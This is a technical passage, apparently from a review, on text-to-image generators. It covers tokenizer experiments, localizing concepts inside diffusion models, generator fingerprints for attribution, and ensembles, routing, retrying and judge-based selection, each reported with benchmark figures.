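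To separate the effects of data and compression, Wu and colleagues trained four tokenizers. They trained two on ImageNet alone and two on ImageNet plus 230,000 images rich in text. Within each pair, one tokenizer reduced the image's width and height 16-fold, and the other reduced them 8-fold, producing four times as many tokens.

| Reduction | ImageNet only | ImageNet and text-rich images |
|---|---|---|
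| 16-fold | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 8-fold | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The extra data raised the share of correct words by 1.0 or 1.5 points, and the weaker compression raised it by about 23 points. Each effect is nearly the same whichever version of the other factor is used, so it makes sense here to say how much each contributes. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer's structure matters more than its training data. That holds for the amounts they tried, but text-rich images made up only about 15% of the larger set.

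Their conclusion also leaves out the training objective. Standard training averages errors over the whole image, so a few illegible words hardly affect the average. Yue and colleagues used specialised recognition networks to compare the text and faces in the original and rebuilt images, and added a penalty for the differences. With the same 16-fold reduction and codebook size, the share of correct words rose from 30.9% to 53.1%.

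They also tested where the information disappears. In a smaller experiment, they used the new penalty to train only the decoder, which turns tokens back into pixels, and the share of correct words rose from 23.5% to 24.2%. Training the whole tokenizer with the penalty raised it to 40.6%. The ordinary tokens had evidently already lost much of the detail, and a better decoder could not restore it.

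### A tokenizer swap that reverses the ranking

Better reconstruction does not always lead to better generation. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed only the tokenizer of their two-stage generator, in which diffusion layers turn an autoregressive network's representations into pixels. They compared three tokenizers:

- Recon, the tokenizer of the image model Emu3.5, learned to rebuild images.
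- Semantic-Recon starts from the features of a vision encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images. Its codebook learned to rebuild images from those features.
- Semantic-LM uses the same features, but its codebook learned by helping Qwen2.5-VL predict text. It has no decoder and cannot produce an image by itself.

The middle column gives the reconstruction FID, where lower is better.

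| Tokenizer | Reconstruction FID | GenEval before diffusion training | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | 1.04 | 57.49 | 54.67 |
| Semantic-Recon | 40.5 | 50.44 | 65.51 |
| Semantic-LM | None | 0 | 64.84 |

Recon leads Semantic-Recon by 7.05 points before diffusion training but trails it by 10.84 afterwards. The effect of changing the tokenizer therefore shifts by almost 18 points depending on what turns the tokens into pixels, whereas the effects in the experiment with four tokenizers were nearly constant. We can't say how much the tokenizer contributes to the failures without specifying the rest of the system.

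Semantic-Recon's weak decoder most likely caused the reversal. It reconstructed images poorly, so the first GenEval score partly reflected the decoder's errors. Once diffusion layers rendered the images instead, what the autoregressive network had learned about objects and their arrangement mattered more. A developer who looked only at the first score would have discarded the tokenizer that led to the better generator.

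Recon's poor result after diffusion training is harder to explain. Exposure bias may be one reason. The diffusion layers were trained with tokens from real images but had to generate from predicted ones, and tokens full of fine detail may be harder to predict. Mao and colleagues' scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

The reversal is too large to put down to luck with the prompts. GenEval has 553 prompts, so with one image per prompt, the gap between two models has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The second gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, while the first is somewhat less certain. A bigger limitation is that Recon and Semantic-Recon differ in both their visual features and the data behind those features, so we can't tell from this experiment which made the difference. Semantic-Recon and Semantic-LM are easier to compare because they share the same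 features, and their final GenEval scores are practically equal. On DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, Semantic-Recon scored higher, 71.1 to 67.7.

These results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, who improved lettering by preserving more detail. GenEval and DPG-Bench mainly test whether an image contains the right things in the right arrangement, and a tokenizer can easily reduce one kind of failure while making another worse.

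### Interventions inside the generating network

Swapping the generating network means training a new model, so researchers usually intervene in an existing one. In causal tracing, for example, they run the model on a normal prompt and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt and restore the stored activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the missing style or object, that layer carries the information.

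*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion to find which layers store information about visual attributes. In the text encoder, exactly one layer stored this information for every kind of attribute tested. In the U-Net, the information was spread over many layers, which differed between attributes. The single location in the text encoder made it possible to edit or remove a concept with a small direct change to the weights.

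*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that causal tracing worked less well for newer models. Its alternative, LocoGen, involves changing the input to selected cross-attention layers and looking directly at the effect on the finished image. This worked for most of the models tested, which included Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. A location found in one version of Stable Diffusion therefore may not apply to another.

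Newer methods also cover transformers. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) locates the blocks that carry a given kind of knowledge and fine-tunes only those. This improved performance on the target task and changed unrelated behaviour less than ordinary fine-tuning. The method is useful for repairs, but its success doesn't show that those blocks caused the original failure.

*SharedSAE* (2026) uses one SAE dictionary for all the blocks of a U-Net and all its denoising steps. To locate a concept, it compares two sets of prompts that differ only in that concept. The score of dictionary feature j in block b is

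average over denoising steps of (share of j with the concept − share of j without it)

where the share is the feature's part of the total activation in that block. If a feature accounts for 6% of the activation when prompts mention a cat and 1% when they don't, its score is 0.05. Features that are active in more than 90% of unrelated prompts do not count, because they would otherwise dominate the results. The matched prompts apply the same principle as a swap of parts, since only one thing changes between the two sets.

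These methods find where a generator handles a concept it can draw. They are less useful for studying a concept it never draws, because there is no successful image to trace. When a failure depends on the seed, researchers could copy activations from a successful run into a failed one, but none of these four studies was designed to do that.

Preference training should be easier to test, because a developer has the same network before and after it. With the same prompts, noise and deterministic sampler, any change in the images must come from the new weights. A useful test would count the failures that training removed and the ones it introduced. Bohacek and colleagues used the right design when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without DPO, but they reported how close the images came to real ones, not these counts. For most commercial models, only the developer could run the test.

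### Fingerprints

Researchers can also look for traces of a generator's design in its images. Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, define such traces in terms of the data manifold, which is the set of all images that could have come from the real data. If x is a generated image and x* is the closest point on the manifold, the artefact in x is

a(x) = x − x*

A generator's fingerprint is the set of artefacts in all the images it can produce.

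Suppose the real data are points on a horizontal line. If a generator's outputs always land 0.2 above the line, every artefact is an upward step of 0.2, and that step is the generator's fingerprint. A second generator whose outputs land exactly on the line has a fingerprint of zero, even if they cover only a tenth of it. Similarly, a GAN that draws perfect rooms but never any people would have no fingerprint. Song and colleagues can detect such omissions only by reversing the comparison and measuring how far real images lie from the generated ones.

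Nobody knows the full manifold, so Song and colleagues use the closest training image instead, comparing images by pixels, frequencies or a vision network's features. Even a flawless new face differs from the closest face in the training set, so the measured artefacts also include normal differences between faces. A classifier has to learn which part of the artefacts is typical of each generator. In tests on images from GANs, VAEs, flow models and diffusion models trained on the same data, the best versions of their method correctly identified the source of 65% to 75% of images, depending on the dataset, compared with 61% to 64% for the best earlier methods.

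Song and colleagues then grouped the artefacts and compared the groups with the generators' design choices. They used normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The type of upsampling, which is how a network enlarges a small grid into a full image, matched best, with an average of 0.64. The type of training loss came second with 0.61. (The published averages for three other choices do not match the values they summarise, but the corrected figures, of which the highest is 0.57 for downsampling, leave the first two places unchanged.)

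Upsampling is a plausible cause, since earlier studies linked it to irregularities in the fine detail of generated images. But the 17 generators in this comparison differ in many ways, and their loss types largely coincide with their families. An earlier study, *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints* (Song and AbdAlmageed, 2022), likewise held the training images constant and found that VAEs and GANs form separate groups. To show that upsampling causes the pattern, researchers would have to train the same network with two kinds of upsampling.

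Much simpler methods now identify more generators. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. It correctly identified the source of 95.0% of images from 27 generators. Its accuracy was 98.9% on a second set of 25 generators, all given the same captions.

The network had no information about how the generators were related. When Livne and colleagues grouped the 27 generators by the network's average activations, seven of the eight they assign to the Flux family formed one group, including HiDream, which reuses the Flux autoencoder. The five versions of Stable Diffusion XL also formed a group, but Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new autoencoder, was separate from them.

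HiDream's position suggests that the autoencoder leaves a strong trace. That trace can't be the whole fingerprint, because about ten of the 25 generators in the second set share one autoencoder and the network still distinguished them. Livne and colleagues also could not separate the effect of a generator's weights from that of its settings, such as guidance strength or the number of denoising steps.

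They did show that the fingerprint does not depend on what a picture contains. They took the fine detail from one generator's image and added it to the coarse structure of another image:

new image = coarse part of host + α × fine part of donor

The host was a real photograph, a picture from another generator or a plain grey field. As α increased, the network increasingly attributed the result to the donor, even when the host was grey. Cutting the donor's detail into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffling them, which destroys any recognisable object, weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

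Two generators with different fingerprints can therefore both draw exactly three cats when the prompt asks for three, while two versions of Stable Diffusion XL with very similar fingerprints could still fail on different prompts. In a test with little training data, a classifier using pixels identified the generator of 91.3% of images, and one using DINOv3 features identified only 44.9%. Vision encoders of this kind discard much of the fingerprint but keep some of it, since 44.9% is still far above the 4% expected by chance. Some of the differences that a DINO-based count of concepts finds between generators could therefore come from texture.

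Fingerprints are more useful for finding parts that generators share, which companies often do not disclose. If two commercial products' fingerprints group together, a failure the products share may come from a reused autoencoder. Separate groups are weaker evidence that the products are independent, because Flux 1.1 Pro fell outside the group with the rest of its family.

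## Combining several generators

If generators fail in different ways, combining several should give better results than using the best one alone. An ensemble can average its members' predictions, mix their outputs or choose among them. The possible gain from each method depends on how much the members' errors overlap.

### The cost of overlapping errors

Suppose M models predict the same quantity. Each model's error has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of all M² covariances divided by M². M of these covariances equal v and the other M(M − 1) equal rv, so

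variance of the average = v(r + (1 − r)/M)

With r = 0.5, averaging four models leaves a variance of 0.625v, compared with 0.25v for independent errors. Adding more models can never reduce the variance below rv, which in this case is 0.5v.

A different method is to choose among finished images. Suppose two models each get 80% of prompts right and both fail on 12% (the pair with a κ of 0.5 in the earlier example). A perfect chooser picks a correct image whenever there is one, so it reaches 88%. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on only 4% of prompts and the chooser would reach 96%. The overlap halves the gain over a single model, from 16 points to 8.

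Even those 8 points may come from the second attempt rather than the second model. If two runs of the first model also both fail on 12% of prompts, a perfect chooser reaches 88% with that model alone. A fair test compares one attempt by each model with two attempts by the better one.

### Averaging scores during diffusion

Several diffusion models can be combined to generate one image. At each denoising step, every model predicts the score from the same noisy image, and the sampler uses the average of these predictions. The models must share a noise level and operate in the same space, either on pixels or on images compressed by the same autoencoder.

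Generators that mix image and noise differently are fairly easy to combine. If a rectified-flow model predicts velocity u for the mixture x = t × image + (1 − t) × noise, its estimate of the clean image is x + (1 − t)u. A diffusion model can estimate the clean image from x/t at noise level s = (1 − t)/t, and the sampler can then average the two estimates. Generators with different autoencoders are much harder to combine, because the same latent values decode to different pictures. A GAN provides only finished images to average, and the result would look like a double exposure.

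Averaging scores is not the same as pooling what the models can draw. A score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability, so averaging two scores corresponds to averaging two logarithms. This gives a product of the models:

p(x) proportional to √( p₁(x) × p₂(x) )

In a mixture, by contrast, each image comes from one model chosen at random. Suppose bird feeders make up 4% of one model's images and 0.01% of another's. They make up about 2% of an equal mixture but only √(0.04 × 0.0001) = 0.2% of the product (before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1). If one model lacks a concept, the product can nearly remove it from the ensemble's images.

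Averaging can also produce things that no member would. Train one model only on the number −1 and another only on +1. Their estimates of the clean value are always −1 and +1, so the average is 0 and the sampler ends at 0. To sample from the mixture, the sampler has to weight each score by how probable the current noisy value is under that model:

mixture score = (p₁ × score₁ + p₂ × score₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

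Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities at the current noise level. With these weights, the estimate becomes tanh(x/s²), exactly as for a single model trained on both numbers.

Averaging two models' scores only approximates sampling from the product of their distributions. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) use bell-shaped distributions of different widths to prove that multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. For variances of 1 and 3, the product has a variance of 1.5 and an equal mixture has a variance of 2. Deterministic sampling with averaged scores, started from a high noise level, gives a variance of √3, or about 1.7.

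### Lower error without better images

Razafindralambo and colleagues also show that averaging more models of the same kind can't raise the expected training loss. To test whether averaging improves images, they trained five U-Nets on CIFAR-10 and four on the FFHQ faces, changing only the random start. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they trained five models, each with a different pair of the ten categories left out. The table gives the FID.

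| Method | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ | CIFAR-10, two categories missing per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 4.79 | 24.20 | 9.65 |
| Best single model | 4.65 | 21.7 | Not given |
| Averaged scores | 4.98 | 23.44 | 7.13 |
| One model chosen at random per image | 4.93 | 20.36 | 5.86 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging reduced the loss from 0.0284 to 0.0280 but made the FID slightly worse. The size of that reduction is weak evidence about r, because even a perfect denoiser has some loss. On FFHQ, averaging beat the typical model but not the best one. These differences are hard to interpret because the single models' scores had a standard deviation of 5.7.

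The results are weak partly because loss is a poor guide to image quality. Razafindralambo and colleagues found that the loss levelled off early in training while the FID kept improving, and that small disturbances to the score changed the FID unpredictably. Another likely reason is that separately trained diffusion models turn the same noise into nearly the same image, so they have few independent errors to cancel.

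Averaging helped more when the models were weak or had gaps in their training data. With only two models, it helped most early in training. As the models improved, the benefit shrank and eventually became a small loss. In the test with missing categories, averaging reduced the FID from 9.65 to 7.13, but choosing one model at random for each image did better, and a single model trained on all ten categories did better still. Razafindralambo and colleagues suggest that averaging concentrates on what the models have in common, as a product of their distributions should.

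### Sampling from the mixture instead

*The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (Skreta, Atanackovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces SuperDiff, a method that uses the mixture weights. This requires knowing how probable the current noisy image is under each model, which is difficult. SuperDiff estimates this probability and updates the estimate at every step, mostly from scores that the sampler needs anyway.

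The experiment combined one model trained on the first five categories of CIFAR-10 with another trained on the last five. The table gives the FID with a deterministic sampler and with a stochastic one.

| Model | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| First five categories only | 14.00 | 15.33 |
| Last five categories only | 13.09 | 13.50 |
| One model trained on all ten | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| Random choice between the two half-models | 4.28 | 3.99 |
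| SuperDiff | 4.41 | 4.00 |

Skreta and colleagues emphasise that SuperDiff beat the model trained on all the data. Its FID was better with the deterministic sampler but not with the stochastic one. On a third measure, which also takes memorization into account, SuperDiff was better with both samplers. More importantly, choosing one of the two half-models at random for each image did just as well, as the theory predicts, because both methods sample from the same mixture. Random choice also requires no running estimate and no shared image space.

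SuperDiff is more useful for generating images that should be probable under both of two models. It adjusts the weight given to each model so that the two probabilities change at the same rate. Skreta and colleagues tested it on 20 pairs of concepts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a separate prompt for each concept, such as "a sunflower" and "a lemon". They scored each image with automatic questions about both concepts and kept the lower of the two scores. SuperDiff averaged 39.9, compared with 32.5 for averaging the network's outputs for the two prompts and 27.6 for a single prompt that named both concepts. The test shows that adjusting the weights helps to blend concepts, but it doesn't show that one generator can make up for another's failures, because both "models" were the same network.

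The researchers' only test with two separately developed diffusion models involved proteins. A folding model confirmed 93% of the structures from the stronger model, Proteus, and 39% of those from FrameDiff. Averaging the two models' scores gave 74%. SuperDiff gave 75% with no preference for either model, and 98% when the researchers biased it towards Proteus. Adding a weaker model can therefore help, but only if the method favours the stronger one.

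Results from decentralised diffusion models are consistent with this. Developers train "expert" networks on different parts of a dataset, and a router estimates which experts suit the current noisy image. *Paris* (2025), *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) all report better images from the two most suitable experts than from averaging all the experts. The last paper used eight experts and also found that two did better than one, and that averaging all eight made the images too smooth.

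Averaging works smoothly when models share an autoencoder and turn the same noise into similar images, but such models probably also share many errors. For example, if the shared autoencoder loses small lettering, no weighting of the models can restore it. Models with different autoencoders or from different families might complement one another better, but the ensemble then has to work with finished images.

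### Mixing outputs

Mixing finished images requires nothing in common between the models. Rezaei, Farnia and Li (2024), in *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse*, give each model i a weight αᵢ, the probability that it generates the next image, and look for the weights that minimise

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼKᵢⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ

Kᵢⱼ is the average similarity between an image from model i and one from model j. For KID, a metric related to FID, fᵢ is −2 times the average similarity between model i's images and real ones. The first term penalises repetition and the second rewards realism. To measure diversity alone, the researchers drop the second term and square the similarities in the first. One divided by this loss estimates the number of distinct types of image.

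Suppose the average squared similarity is 0.2 between two images from the same model, which corresponds to five types, and 0.05 between two images from different models. An equal mix of the two models has a loss of ¼(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.125, which corresponds to eight types. This is the variance formula again, with v = 0.2 and r = 0.25. If images from different models were as similar as images from the same model, the mix would still have only five types.

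Nobody knows K and f in advance, and estimating them takes images that may cost money. Rezaei and colleagues therefore learn the weights while generating:

1. Generate one image from each model.
2. Estimate K and f from all the images so far.
3. Subtract an allowance from each model's estimated loss. The allowance is larger for models with few images, so that an unlucky start does not rule them out.
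4. Find the weights that minimise the adjusted loss. This is a convex quadratic problem, so standard software can solve it reliably.
5. Choose a model at random with those weights, generate an image and return to step 2.

For m models and T images, the expected gap between the result and the best possible mixture is at most proportional to √(m log T / T).

The researchers tested this on five generators of FFHQ faces: a diffusion model, a VAE and three GANs. The best mixture had an FID of 170.1, compared with 185.1 for the best single model. (The FID values are high because they come from DINOv2's features instead of the usual network's.) Four of the models each contributed between 8% and 40% of the mixture's images, and the fifth contributed 1%. *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (2026) also reports that mixtures did better than the best single generator. Its pool of ImageNet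 models includes two diffusion models, an autoregressive model and a GAN.

These results are decent evidence that generators from different families cover somewhat different parts of the data, but some of the measured variety could be in texture rather than subjects or layouts. Neither study compares a mixture across families with a mixture of equally good models from a single family, so it is unclear how much the difference in design contributes.

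Mixing also never improves an individual image. If one model satisfies 80% of prompts and another 60%, an equal mix satisfies 70%. Rezaei and colleagues warn that users should judge gains in diversity alongside quality, because a bad model can add variety too. An equal mix of Kandinsky and Stable Diffusion 1.5 would draw both bird feeders and DVD discs, but each about half as often as the model that can draw it.

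### Sending each prompt to one model

Routing tries to do better than a fixed mix by predicting which model suits a prompt. The router in Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation*, selects the model with the highest value of

predicted quality − λ × cost

where a larger λ saves more computation. The pool included Stable Diffusion XL at several numbers of denoising steps, faster versions of it, FLUX.1 dev and Infinity, an autoregressive model. The router learned from automatic quality scores for four images per prompt.

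At about 600 trillion operations per image, the router's choices averaged an aesthetic score of 7.11. FLUX.1 dev alone scored 6.98 and used 1,786 trillion. The router tended to use Infinity for scenery and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL for cartoons and paintings, so the models seem to have different strengths. However, the aesthetic score measures how attractive an image is, not whether it contains what the prompt describes.

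The router also fell well short of a perfect one. In a test without FLUX.1 dev, the best single model scored 1.03 on ImageReward, a measure based on human preferences. The router scored 1.09, while a perfect router could have scored 1.45 at the same cost. The router relies on CLIP's text encoder, so it can hardly send two prompts to different models if CLIP represents them almost identically.

Part of the perfect router's lead is probably luck. Suppose two models each succeed half the time on every prompt, and a researcher generates one image per prompt with each. Picking whichever model succeeded would appear to give 75% accuracy, but the same choices would give 50% on new images.

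In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) found this problem on GenEval. They generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5 Medium, and with Flow-GRPO, a version of 3.5 Medium trained further to do well on such prompts. Without Flow-GRPO, choosing the best model for each prompt seemed to raise accuracy from 66.6% to 71.5%. When they chose the model using two of the images and tested that choice on the other two, accuracy was slightly lower than with the best single model.

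They also measured what happens after the best model fails on a prompt.

| Models in the pool | Accuracy of the best model | Success when it tries again | Success of the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 93.7% | 43% | 19% |
| Without Flow-GRPO | 66.6% | 32% | 22% |

If a perfect judge picked the better of two images per prompt, generating both with the same model would raise accuracy to about 96% with all four models included and 77% with Flow-GRPO excluded. Using a different model for the second image would raise it to 95% and 74%, respectively.

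The 19% is also good evidence that these models share failures. The best of the other three gets about two-thirds of all prompts right, so if the models failed independently, it would also get about two-thirds of Flow-GRPO's failed prompts right. But Flow-GRPO and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium have the same origin, and mistakes by GenEval's detector can look like shared failures. The figure could be quite different for unrelated models.

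### A router against repeated attempts

*OctoT2I* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more capable router, which chooses among five models and checks the result. The router sends a request for a snowboard to the fast model SD-Turbo and a request for five hamburgers to Flow-GRPO. It scored 0.96 on GenEval, compared with 0.93 for Flow-GRPO alone.

Xu and colleagues compared OctoT2I with a simple alternative. They had Flow-GRPO generate up to four images per prompt, stopping when the same judge accepted one. If the judge accepted none, they took the image with the highest score. This method reached 0.962 with an average of 1.26 images per prompt. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, retrying scored 0.621 and OctoT2I scored 0.619, although OctoT2I kept a lead on complex prompts. Alternating between Flow-GRPO and a second strong model, SANA-1.5, lowered the retry score to 0.612.

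OctoT2I's clear advantage is its lower computing time. It used about 0.53 times the computing time of one Flow-GRPO image, compared with 1.29 times for repeated attempts, though the two measurements come from different hardware. Easy prompts don't need the best model, and the router can identify many of them.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy that routing can add. If the best model for a given prompt succeeds with probability q, no way of choosing models can produce a correct image in R attempts with a probability above

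1 − (1 − q)ᴿ

The possible gain over the best single model therefore depends on how often another model has a higher q. Xu and colleagues estimate this gain at 0.7 to 2.9 points for OctoT2I's five models with one image per prompt.

A pool dominated by one model may understate what routing could do. Hu and colleagues' scores on difficult prompts allow a rough check with two more evenly matched models. GPT-Image-2.5 averages 15.2% over the nine skills and Seedream 5.0 Pro averages 14.8%. Sending each skill to the better of the two would give 18.0%, a gain of almost 3 points. Adding Nano Banana Pro would raise the result to 24.1%, only 0.8 points above that model's own average of 23.3%, because it is the best of the three on seven of the nine skills. These estimates could be too low because they ignore differences within a skill, or too high because they assume that the router always recognises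 the skill and that the measured rankings hold for new prompts.

### What a judge can and cannot fix

Both retrying and choosing among several models' images depend on a judge. For one prompt, let q be the share of correct images, and let τ₁ and τ₀ be the shares of correct and incorrect images that the judge accepts. With unlimited attempts, the odds that the accepted image is correct are

q/(1 − q) × τ₁/τ₀

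Suppose 75% of a model's images are correct, or odds of 3 to 1. A judge that accepts 90% of correct images and 10% of incorrect ones multiplies the odds by 9, which raises accuracy among the accepted images to 96%. If the judge instead accepts 95% of correct images and 55% of incorrect ones, accuracy rises only to 84%.

These rates are close to those Xu and colleagues measured. With up to five attempts, the better judge, a small model trained for GenEval-style prompts, raised the accuracy of FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, from 66.5% to 81.8%. The worse judge, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised it to 72.2%, or 76.6% with a stricter threshold. Some of the gain from selection therefore depends on using a judge trained for the kind of prompts in the test.

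Judging also takes time. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports that CLIPScore takes 14 milliseconds per image and LLaVA-OneVision, a much larger judge, takes 500, while its generator needed about 800 to draw the image. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) notes that researchers often don't count this time. Given the same total time as a heavier judge, its lighter judge improved GenEval scores by 3.1% over the heavier one when choosing between two images, but by only 0.5% when choosing among six.

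More images also give a biased judge more chances to pick one that its bias wrongly favors. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* describes this as a common problem in searches over many candidates, and found that the best judge depended on the skill being tested. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that judges trained without captions did poorly in tests with FLUX.1 dev because they scored image quality without accounting for the prompt.

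If the judge cannot detect the errors that the generators make, τ₁ and τ₀ are equal and selection does not improve accuracy. Suppose every model in an ensemble draws five fingers correctly 20% of the time, and the judge cannot distinguish five fingers from six. The accepted hand is still correct only 20% of the time, however many images the judge evaluates. This is a realistic concern when developers build the judge from the same vision encoder they used to train the generators.

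If no model ever draws what the prompt asks for, q is zero for all of them and even a perfect judge can't help. An ensemble of the four models that Bohacek and colleagues tested would still produce too few solid white areas on documents. Xu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generate four images for each of 2,000 prompts, and for about a fifth of the prompts, a checker applying GenEval's rules rejected all four. More attempts would produce an acceptable image for some of these prompts, but not for those where q is practically zero.

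Rewriting the prompt can sometimes raise scores more than selecting among several images. On GenEval 2, the generator Z-Image-Turbo scored 30.4 out of 100 with one image per prompt. Retrying with a judge raised the score to 34.6, and even choosing the best of five images with the benchmark's own scoring model raised it only to 48.7. GEMS, a system that plans and rewrites prompts for the same generator, scored a reported 63.5. Seeds and settings may differ between the two studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the generator could satisfy many of these requests if they were worded differently.
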